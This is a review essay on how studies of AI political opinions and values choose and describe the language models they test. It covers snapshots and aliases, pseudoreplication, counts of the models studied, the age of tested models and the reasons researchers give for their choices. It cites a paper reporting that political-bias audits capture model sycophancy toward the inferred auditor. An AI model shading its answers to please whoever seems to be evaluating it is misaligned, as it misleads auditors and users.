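# Which Language Models Are Studied in Evaluations of AI Opinions and Values, and How Far the Findings Generalise

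## What is being measured, and what counts as "the model"?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Well-known products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers have given language models questionnaires that pollsters, political scientists and psychologists wrote for people, and have reported the answers as the opinions or values of "AI", of "LLMs" or of a named chatbot. To interpret such a report, readers need to know what the questionnaire measures when a model answers it, and which system gave the answers.

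### Attitudes, opinions and values

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, reviewed this research and took their definitions from social science. They follow the social scientist Bergman (1998) in treating "attitude" and "opinion" as synonyms for an agent's construction and evaluation of an object. They do not use an older distinction, in which an attitude is a lasting orientation toward an object and an opinion is the visible expression of that attitude. When Bergman's definition is applied to a language model, the agent is the model, the object is the topic of the question, and the construction and evaluation are whatever computation goes on inside the model. Bergman defines a value as the evaluation of "an array of objects by a group of agents". In practice, opinions are views that a poll on current issues might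 measure, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, and values are the ethical and cultural priorities behind them, which usually change more slowly.

A language model learns from text by an enormous number of people and can produce many of their viewpoints on request. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) therefore separates the model from the characters it can simulate, of which the helpful assistant is only the default. On his account, "language models can do X" is shorthand for "we found a character, running on this model, that does X". Even if one doesn't accept the whole theory, a survey question sent with no further instruction measures the default assistant, and adding an instruction to answer as a retired farmer changes what is measured.

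Most researchers avoid the question of what, if anything, the model believes. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use psychological terms for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying mental state. From here on, "opinion" and "value" also refer only to such patterns.

Even in the thin sense, a score can mislead. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and risk-taking that included items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A consistently anxious respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second, while a respondent who only leans toward the high end of the scale agrees with both. On the personality test, that lean accounted for 81 to 90 percent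 of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation among 20,993 people, and five models gave the same number for every item. The percentages may well differ for political items, but two models could also score far apart on an opinion survey only because one says yes more often.

### The common tests

The questions usually come from public opinion surveys. Ma and colleagues found that most studies of opinions use American surveys, such as the American National Election Studies or the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and compare the model's answers with the human respondents' answers. For values, many researchers use the World Values Survey, which social scientists run in dozens of countries, and ask which country's population a model's answers most resemble.

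The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements. The respondent agrees or disagrees with each, and the website converts the answers into a position on an economic axis and a social one. Moral dilemmas force a choice between two bad outcomes, such as which of two groups a car should hit. Open-ended requests have no answer options. The researcher asks for an essay or advice, and a person or a second language model judges which side the text takes. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the judge's errors affect the results.

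### What a model name covers

Milička complains that academic authors use "ChatGPT" for at least three things: the character that users meet on the website, the whole apparatus behind it including the interface and its parameters, and the bare underlying model. The confusion is easier to sort out with the equation that Ye and colleagues give for how a model generates text:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

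Here $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far, $\theta$ is the set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that training produced, and $P$ is the probability of each possible next token. In the narrow sense, "the model" is $f$ with one particular $\theta$. Retraining the model changes $\theta$. A website that adds its own instructions before the user's question changes $x_{<t}$. The program that picks each token from the probabilities can also be set to choose more or less randomly. Any of these changes can alter an answer while the model's displayed name stays the same.

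From the top down, a full description of a tested system would run through six layers.

Naming the company does little to identify the model. OpenAI's developer catalogue, *Models*, had more than ninety entries in August 2026, including some for speech or images and several marked as the version "used in ChatGPT". Naming the product, meaning the app or website, can still leave the model unclear. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), eligible paying ChatGPT customers began to receive GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and free users did not, so two people using ChatGPT on the same afternoon could get answers from different models.

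The model family is the level below the product. GPT-5.6, for example, comprises Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and price. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to Sol. The next level down is the snapshot, a version whose parameters no longer change. Developers also offer aliases, names that point to whichever snapshot is current. OpenAI regularly changes what its alias "chat-latest" points to.

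A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns developers about this in its documentation. The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" has no date but refers to a fixed snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5", from the previous generation, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot.

The fifth layer is the access route. Researchers mostly send questions by code through an API, while the public mostly uses a chat interface, and the two may give different answers. The last layer is the settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and some newer models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five reasoning levels, from low to max. The available settings also limit which models a study can include. A common way to score a multiple-choice question is to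 use the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and "C". GPT-6 Astra does not provide these probabilities or accept a custom temperature, so a researcher whose method depends on either has to leave it out.

A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, while anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and still run it years later. A company can release both kinds. OpenAI, known for closed models, released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025.

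The other distinction is between base models and assistants. A base model has had only pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, on human-written examples and human ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions. Given a survey question, a base model continues the text, perhaps with another survey question, while an assistant answers or declines to. As Ye and colleagues note, most public-facing models have had this further training, and evaluation research concentrates on them. Its findings are therefore about assistants, even where a paper's title refers to language models.

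### Samples, populations and a very talkative respondent

In opinion polling, the target population is the group a pollster wants to describe, such as all adults in Germany. A census covers every member of that group, while a sample covers only some of them. If the pollster draws the sample at random from a reasonably complete list, they can use probability theory to estimate how far its answers are likely to differ from the population's. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as the students in a professor's own lecture. It may happen to resemble the population, but the way it was chosen gives no reason to think so.

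Nobody keeps a complete list of language models, and it is unclear what should count as one entry. Researchers would have to decide whether a dated snapshot counts separately from the one it replaced, and whether a hobbyist's slightly retrained copy of an open-weight model counts as much as the model behind ChatGPT. A researcher interested in influence on the public would want to weight products by their number of users, but one interested in how training shapes opinions would not. These are different target populations, and a study has to pick one before anybody can say whether its models represent it.

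Meyer and colleagues came about as close to a census as possible. They tried to collect nearly every open-weight model that met their criteria on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model files, and ended with 46, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They had no comparable way to list closed models. They tested ten, judged that too few for separate statistical conclusions, and presented those results only as description.

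Models also resemble each other for reasons that mostly don't apply to respondents in a well-sampled poll. Milička points out that developers train on much the same public text, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that newer models learn partly from text that older ones generated. Ten models that agree may therefore provide much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

The comparison with polling fails most completely when questions are repeated. A person who answers the same question a million times is still one person. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls a million data packets from a single run of a simulated wireless network "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Counting them as a million units is called pseudoreplication, and it makes the margins of error far too narrow. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*,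 describes the same error in psychology, where an author collects 1,000 replies from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is useful because its answers vary from run to run. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates the unit of observation, a single reply, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Each fresh session counts separately when the conclusion is about how one snapshot behaves, but when it is about models, each model counts once, however many replies went into its average.

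*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) compares a model to a call centre with a small hidden staff, one of whom answers each call. Someone who calls forever will learn the staff's average opinion exactly, but will still know only about that staff. The paper uses this comparison to discuss models that stand in for human populations. It applies equally well to generalising from one model to others.

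### From 80 runs to "language models"

Suppose a researcher sends one snapshot of an OpenAI model the statement "Large companies should pay more tax" 100 times through the API, and the model agrees 80 times. The researcher could report this result as any of the claims below. They are ordered roughly from narrowest to broadest, and each adds another assumption.

1. "This snapshot, with this prompt and these settings, agrees about 80 percent of the time." The runs must be independent, with a fresh session each time and no stored reply served up again, and the system must have stayed the same throughout. If so, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 71 to 87 percent.
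2. "This snapshot agrees that large companies should pay more tax." The answer must now survive other wordings, other answer labels and other settings. That is a real hurdle. Lin's 2027 review recounts how GPT models seemed to show human-like preferences in moral dilemmas until other researchers replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed many of them.
3. "The model family agrees." Larger and smaller siblings, and earlier and later snapshots, must answer like the one in the test.
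4. "ChatGPT agrees." The product must actually serve this family to the users in question, and its hidden instructions, memory and web search must leave the answer alone.
5. "OpenAI's models agree." So must the company's other lines, including the open-weight ones that ChatGPT does not use.
6. "AI chatbots agree." Other companies, with their own training methods and their own policies on political questions, must have arrived at the same result. Lin's workflow paper advises against taking this for granted: an effect in one family, such as GPT-4, may be absent in another, such as Claude.
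7. "Language models agree." The claim now takes in base models, small open-weight models, models built mainly for languages other than English and, if the author means the present tense to last, models that do not exist yet.

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to a million would shrink the interval in the first claim to almost nothing, but it would not help justify the assumptions behind the other six claims.

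An author can also generalise too far from the topics tested. Calling a model "economically left-wing" on the basis of one statement about company tax assumes that this statement can represent many others on wages, trade and public spending. Longer questionnaires reduce that problem, but they don't widen the range of models tested.

Milička observes that research on language models has mostly tested claims of the form "there is a model that…", which a single model is enough to establish. For example, the 80 runs would refute the claim that no language model ever endorses higher taxes on companies. To say what language models in general endorse, a researcher needs to test more models and have a reason to think that they resemble the rest.

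## Which models have published studies tested?

Two literature reviews from 2024 counted how often each model appeared in research on AI opinions and values. In both, the most common was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which ran the first public version of ChatGPT. These counts are now out of date, but many general statements about the politics of "LLMs" are still based on the studies the reviews covered.

### The first wave, 2022 to 2024

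Ma and colleagues searched computational linguistics proceedings and preprints from 2022 onwards for words such as "attitude", "culture" and "moral", completing most of the search by June 2024. They counted 37 models in the 67 works they kept, treating all sizes of a model as one. GPT-3.5 appeared in 30 works, GPT-3 in 22 and GPT-4 in 21. Among open-weight models, Llama 2 appeared in 17 works and Mistral in 9.

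Many of the 37 models appeared only once, including DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen. The list also includes BERT and GPT-2, which are older than chatbots. Ma and colleagues included studies of personality, truthfulness and the ability to infer what other people think, so not all 67 works measured opinions or values. The count for GPT-3.5 is probably too low, because Ma and colleagues list "ChatGPT" as a separate model, and in 2023 an author who wrote "ChatGPT" usually meant GPT-3.5.

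Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, looked only at studies that used the Political Compass Test. In February 2024 they searched Google Scholar, a preprint server and the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. They found 57 articles that mentioned the political compass together with language models, 12 of which used the test to evaluate a model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5. Only five also tested another model, and only three tested an open one.

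The evidence looks even more limited in their appendix, which describes each study. A student thesis and a think-tank report both reuse answers that the researcher David Rozado had collected for a third article, so the 12 articles represent only ten rounds of testing. The label "GPT-3.5" also covers several systems. Some authors name text-davinci-003, others gpt-3.5-turbo, and others only "ChatGPT". In four of the studies, somebody typed the statements into the ChatGPT website by hand. Only two of the 12 articles tested many models, one covering 14 and the other 24.

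Later reviewers have not produced a comparable count. Ye and colleagues note which model families support each finding, often just "GPT series, Llama series", but they don't count how many studies tested each one. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) has a table of studies that gave language models the World Values Survey, but the table ends in 2024. Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues collected 189 papers on language models in survey research in *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025). They planned to record which models each paper discusses, but had not yet done so.

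### What computational linguists use in general

A much larger and more recent count covers more than research on opinions and values. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, nearly everything it held from 2018 to 24 June 2026.

There were too many papers to read by hand, so Dong and colleagues used a language model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. They gave it the text of each paper without the bibliography and asked it to list every model the researchers had run themselves. This included models they had built, retrained, queried through an API or used for comparison, but not models they had only cited. Gemma had to support each name with a quotation from the paper that included the name. This produced 689,588 mentions. Dong and colleagues then merged different spellings of the same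 name and used fixed rules to sort the names into types, such as closed models and open-weight models.

They checked the extraction in two ways. First, they compared 425 extracted models from 100 papers with the original PDFs and found an average accuracy of 94.6 percent. This check catches models that Gemma listed wrongly, but few of the models that it missed. Second, they repeated the whole extraction with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another company, Alibaba, and the two sets of results agreed 96.7 percent of the time on average. Two language models can make the same mistake, but errors of a few percent would hardly change the overall findings.

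Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8 percent use at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Over the whole period, 20,575 papers do, and 95 percent of those use OpenAI's models. The table gives the number of papers for each developer, counting a paper once for each developer whose models it uses. A dash means that Dong and colleagues give no figure.

| Developer | Papers using its closed models | Papers using its open-weight models |
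|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19,619 | – |
| Google | 4,793 | 4,372 |
| Anthropic | 3,383 | – |
| Alibaba | 566 | 8,788 |
| Meta | – | 15,126 |
| Mistral AI | – | 5,359 |
| DeepSeek | – | 3,815 |

Open-weight models appear in 22,883 papers, slightly more than closed models do. About two thirds of those 22,883 papers use a model from Meta, mostly from its Llama family. Among open-weight mentions where the size is known, 44 percent are of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Findings about "open models" are therefore often based on small models.

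Published studies now use open-weight models more often than closed ones, though the use of both has grown. At the field's three main conferences, 33 percent of papers in 2023 used a closed model and 23 percent used an open-weight one. In the first half of 2026, 65 percent used a closed model and 88 percent used an open-weight one, with many papers using both.

These figures count models used as tools the same way as models whose own opinions are under study. Röttger and colleagues, for example, used a version of GPT-4 to judge whether other models' essays agreed with a statement. Much of OpenAI's 95 percent may come from models that wrote training examples, labelled data or graded answers. The audit also leaves out political science and psychology journals, where many opinion studies appear. It shows which models researchers tend to use, and that OpenAI's lead in the early opinion studies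 was part of a wider habit of using its models, but not what share of opinion studies test an OpenAI model today.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely include Chinese models, the most visible change since the first wave. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a questionnaire on cultural values to eight models: three from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 statements of a German voting-advice website to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested one model from each of five developers, including xAI and DeepSeek. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also tested models from five developers,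 with Anthropic in place of xAI.

A study can include a model but collect little data on it. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) tested six models, three of them from DeepSeek. DeepSeek Chat had a response rate of only 12.7 percent, while the other five models answered nearly everything.

Some researchers now test only open-weight models and pick them by country. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests small and large versions of Llama from the United States, Mistral from Europe and Qwen from China. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests three models chosen from three cultural settings, including Google's Gemma 3 and a Qwen model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives the Political Compass Test to eight models across 14 languages and 300 experimental configurations,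 but all eight belong to two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest of these recent opinion panels. It tested 26 models from 14 developers on three political questionnaires. Nineteen of the models are American, including eight from OpenAI, five are Chinese, one is French and one is Canadian. Panels of about this size already existed in 2024, when Rozado tested 24 models and another study, cited in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), tested 43.

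Some studies still test models from only one or two developers. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, used 14 languages but only two products, ChatGPT and Gemini. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, criticise the literature because it "still leans heavily on one-shot evaluations of single model versions". Their own case study follows several versions, but all are GPT models. Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* compares GPT-5 only with the company's earlier models.

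Published studies rarely test models built for one country or region. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) lists 22 models, of which twelve are from OpenAI and two are from Russian companies (Alice from Yandex and GigaChat from Sber). It measures psychological traits, and studies of political opinions that include such models are hard to find. *Location Not Found* (2026) covers 32 models, including Falcon 3 from the United Arab Emirates, but it tests whether models assume an American setting when a question names no country, rather than what opinions they express. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests models from developers in the United States, the European Union and China and from a Saudi–Chinese project. One of these models had extra training to represent Arabic-speaking culture, but the researchers could not place its answers on their cultural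 map.

Base models are just as uncommon. Several of the older models in Ma and colleagues' list are base models, such as GPT-2. Among recent studies, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) is unusual in testing both base models and assistants, 11 models in all.

The table below lists 15 recent studies, including *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers asked ten models to choose between regions described as equivalent. The studies are illustrative examples chosen for variety, not a systematic sample, so the proportions in the table can't be generalised to the whole literature. Each row is based on the study's abstract or its main description of the models, and a dash means that the information isn't given there. A paper's appendix or published code may identify the models more precisely.

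| Study | Date | Models | Developers and countries | Access route | Exact snapshots of closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Only a Little to the Left* | Mar 2025 | 11, including GPT-3.5 and base models | Include OpenAI (US) | – | – |
| Yuksel and colleagues | Apr 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini | OpenAI, Google (US) | – | No |
| *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* | Jul 2025 | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 7 to 123 billion parameters | Meta (US), Mistral (France), Alibaba (China) | Downloaded weights | No closed models |
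| *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* | Oct 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek's version of Llama 8B, o1, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek (China); OpenAI, Anthropic (US) | – | No |
| Luther and Brown | Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large | DeepSeek (China); OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta (US); Mistral (France) | – | No |
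| *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* | Jan 2026 | 10, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic (US) | – | No |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Jan 2026 | 26 | 14 developers (US, China, France, Canada) | OpenRouter, a gateway | No |
| *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* | Apr 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (US); DeepSeek (China) | Requesty, a gateway | No |
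| *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* | Aug 2026 | More than 10, including three Qwen2.5 models | US, EU, China, a Saudi–Chinese project | API for the largest | – |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | Sep 2026 | Eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models | Google (US), Alibaba (China) | Downloaded weights | No closed models |
| *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* | Sep 2026 | Three, including Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model | Include Google (US), Alibaba (China) | Downloaded weights | No closed models |
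| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Nov 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (US); DeepSeek (China) | API | No |
| *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* | Nov 2026 | 22, including GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.5, Alice and GigaChat | Eight developers (US, China, Russia) | OpenAI API, Together AI, Yandex Cloud | No; two names are aliases |
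| Kurtulus and Kruspe | 2025 or later | ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek | OpenAI, xAI (US); DeepSeek (China) | – | No |
| OpenAI | 2025 or later | GPT-5 instant, GPT-5 thinking, earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI (US) | Developer's own systems | No |

Even this varied selection relies on well-known models, with at least eleven of the 15 panels including an OpenAI model. Nine panels have ten models or fewer. At least eleven include a model from a Chinese developer, whereas Röttger and colleagues mention such a model, Qwen, in only one of their 12 studies.

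The last column matters because a developer's name for a model may not identify an exact version. The *Political Bias Audits* paper gives more detail than most by printing the identifier used to request each model, but "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, and "deepseek-reasoner" contains no version number. Only two of the 26 identifiers in Sakhawat and colleagues' list include a date, and both belong to open-weight models.

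Their paper is also inconsistent about which models they tested. The methods section gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as examples, but the full list has Claude 4 Sonnet and no Llama 3.1. A results table includes Gemma 2, but the list has Gemma 3. These may be errors left over from an earlier draft, but readers cannot tell from the paper whether they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How old the tested models are

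*Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, which appeared in January 2026, describes its ten models as state-of-the-art, but they include GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. *Do large language models rank moral values?* started testing GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that same month. The old models also affected the result. *Regional Bias* reports a 3.8-fold difference between the most biased model, GPT-3.5, and the least biased.

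Other papers from 2026 show smaller gaps of the same kind. The right-hand column below lists a newer model that the same developer had already released when the paper came out.

| Paper | Published | Model tested | Newer model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* | Jan 2026 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* | Apr 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
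| *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* | Aug 2026 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen 3 |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | Sep 2026 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Nov 2026 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

The two studies were out of date at publication for different reasons. *Political Bias Audits* ran its tests and was published in April 2026, but it tested GPT-4o, which was already an old model. The moral values study tested more current models, but its queries ended in April and the paper appeared in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in between.

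Several groups have measured this lag across larger bodies of research, either in medicine or in evaluations of language models more generally, so their figures are only a rough guide to opinion studies. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compared language models. The median age of a model at publication was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The typical lag has therefore stopped growing, but the slowest tenth of papers has fallen further behind. In 2026 those papers reported on models at least 1,295 days old, about the age of the original GPT-4 that autumn.

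The age of the models tested depends heavily on the type of publication. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median preprint evaluated a model released three months earlier, while the median randomised trial evaluated one released 21 months earlier. It measures this lag from the newest model family each paper names, so the other models tested may be older. Opinion studies need no patients and can be finished in days, and many appear first as preprints, so their lag should usually be closer to three months. This makes it harder to explain a January 2026 paper on GPT-3.5 by slow publishing.

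Testing an older model can be useful. Luther and Brown tested GPT-4 alongside GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which lets readers compare generations. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 hand-picked publications, found that the newest model in a paper was typically about nine months old when the paper appeared. Its author thinks slower research remains good evidence about the system it tested. A present-tense conclusion about what "AI" does is a problem when it rests on a model that has since been replaced.

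*Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the models tested in 18,574 papers from applied fields with the most capable model available at the time, and finds that the typical paper's models were clearly weaker. The gap was about a third as large among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place and used a model with a known capability score, perhaps because researchers who record dates also choose models more carefully. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full gave a test date. Without one, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose an old model or took a long time to publish, so they can't work out how large the gap was when the tests took place.

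## What reasons do researchers give for their choice of models?

Researchers often explain their choice of models in a sentence or two of the methods section, if at all. They may choose a model because many people use it, it is among the most capable, it is cheap or easy to access, anyone can download it, or earlier studies tested it. They may also want models from several countries or developers. Each of these reasons can be sensible, but each supports only some conclusions. The examples below come from six studies published in 2025 and 2026, too few to show how common each reason is.

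Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for their choice of models in *Large Means Left*, which tested seven open-weight models on the 38 statements of the German voting-advice website Wahl-O-Mat. They chose "the most popular open-source models from Hugging Face" and printed each model's monthly downloads. They also mention low cost, easy access, high benchmark scores and the use of Llama and Mistral models in previous studies. Their research question was another reason, because they wanted models of different sizes, and their main finding is that larger models lean further left.

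### Wide use and top capability

Popularity is a good reason to test a model when the claim is about what people are exposed to, as long as popularity is measured by counting those people. Exler and colleagues begin their paper with ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users and the risk of influencing voters, but they tested no OpenAI model. Their download counts measure how often a model's files were fetched, not how many people use the model, since one download may serve a single student or a company with a million customers.

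Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave a questionnaire on cultural values to five American and five Chinese models. They selected the models "most popularly used in their respective countries' origin as well as globally". Their table lists each model's company and approximate size, but not its number of users. Three of the five Chinese models are different sizes of Qwen2.5.

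Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, ties his choice of models more closely to public use. He tested GPT 5.4 mini because ChatGPT switched free users to it at busy times or after they reached their usage limits. He tested Grok 4.3 because it answered users on xAI's website and on the social network X. He doesn't give the share of conversations that each model handled.

That share limits what a study of one popular product can show about exposure overall. Suppose a product handles a share $w$ of all conversations on a topic and takes the left-wing side in a proportion $a$ of them. The other products might take that side never or always, so the proportion across all products lies between

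$$wa \quad \text{and} \quad wa + (1 - w).$$

If the product handles 70 percent of conversations and takes the left-wing side in 80 percent of those, the overall figure lies between 56 and 86 percent. If it handles only 20 percent, the range is 16 to 96 percent, which is too wide to be very informative.

Choosing models for their popularity does not help support a claim about language models in general, where each model counts equally however many people use it, and may even mislead. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, argues that a controversial answer harms a company more when hundreds of millions of people use its product, because the product attracts more scrutiny. If so, popular models may give more cautious answers about politics than less popular ones.

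Models chosen for their capability may also be unrepresentative. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) describes Gemini 2.0, one of the three models it tests, as "state-of-the-art". Testing the most capable models makes sense if the question is whether a political lean persists in them. But if Exler and colleagues are right that larger models lean more strongly, results from the largest models would overstate the lean of the small ones that people run on their own computers.

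### Cost, access, open weights and earlier work

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose money. They chose gpt-5-nano partly because it was efficient enough for their longest runs, and they spent only about 70 US dollars on API access. Low cost explains such a choice and lets researchers ask more questions or add more models, but it is no reason to expect a more expensive model to answer the same way.

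Limited access can also force researchers to change which models they study. Before collecting data, Timoneda publicly registered a rule that he would use the most recent generally available model from each of six developers. Anthropic's newest was then Claude Fable 5, but the access arrangement for it would have ended before the study did, so he used Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the exception. Fixing the rule in advance prevents a researcher from dropping a model whose answers weaken the result, and it lets readers see any departure from the rule.

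Exler and colleagues value open models for their low cost. A stronger argument for using them is that their parameters remain available, which supports a claim that the result is repeatable, although a repeatable result may still hold for only one model.

Testing the same models as an earlier study allows a direct comparison with it. Exler and colleagues found that some of the same models agreed less with centre-right parties on the new Wahl-O-Mat than they had in previous work on an older version. Because the models were the same, the new version's different statements are a likely explanation. But if every study reuses the previous one's models, new studies don't widen the range of models tested.

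### A spread of countries or developers

Segerer gave a 40-item questionnaire on personal values to Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, taking them to represent "different underlying architectures, training methodologies, and cultural influences". DeepSeek gave lower ratings to statements about power and achievement, which Segerer links to collectivist cultural norms. But if the models differ in all three ways, the result cannot show which difference led to the lower ratings.

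Segerer acknowledges another explanation, that DeepSeek's developers may have designed it to avoid presenting itself as ambitious. In one reply, DeepSeek wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or desire to impress others. Gemini also denied having personal desires, but still rated the description "a little like me". That difference could come from each company's ideas about how a chatbot should talk about itself.

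The problem is easy to see in a simple model of the scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{country effect} + \text{company effect}$$

With one company per country, researchers observe only the sum of the last two terms. If DeepSeek scores one point below average, the whole point might be due to China or to DeepSeek. More runs would not separate the two effects. Researchers need several companies from each country, so that they can compare differences within countries with differences between them.

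Sukiennik and colleagues come closer to this design, but their ten models come from only six companies. OpenAI made three of the five American models, and Alibaba made three of the five Chinese ones. The American models are also much larger on average, by the paper's rough estimates. This sample is a weak basis for their conclusion that there is "no reason for concern" about Chinese models imposing misaligned cultural values on users.

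Exler and colleagues compared one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, with one American model, Simplescaling S1, and inferred that cultural differences were unlikely to matter because the two differed by only 1.8 percentage points on a left–right score. A small difference could also mean that a country effect and a company effect cancelled out. The national labels are doubtful too, because both 32-billion-parameter models are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba.

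Researchers who choose one model per developer face the same difficulty when they make claims about developers, because they cannot tell from a single release whether its behaviour reflects a lasting policy of the developer or just that version. Timoneda found clear differences between the six systems he tested, but he also found that, on abortion, Grok 4.3 treated liberal users differently from how Grok 3 did.

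### No stated reason

Some papers don't explain their choice of models. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of studies that used language models, reports "inconsistent reporting in model choice". Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, likewise write that researchers often leave the choice "uninterrogated". Without a stated reason, readers cannot tell whether researchers used the first model available or tried several and reported the one with the most striking answers.

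### When one product is enough

Testing a single product is the right choice when the study is about that product. Michaelov and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of closed models, advise researchers interested in AI's effects on people and society to focus on the systems people currently use, as long as they explicitly justify the choice. They compare this with earlier research on Google Translate, where gender bias mattered because so many people relied on the service, whether or not other translation programs had the same bias.

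*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) investigates how ChatGPT's responses differ with inferred political orientation. Because the question is only about ChatGPT, adding open-weight models would not make the answer more accurate. Researchers would learn more by testing how ChatGPT itself varies, for example between its free and paid versions, across languages and from month to month.

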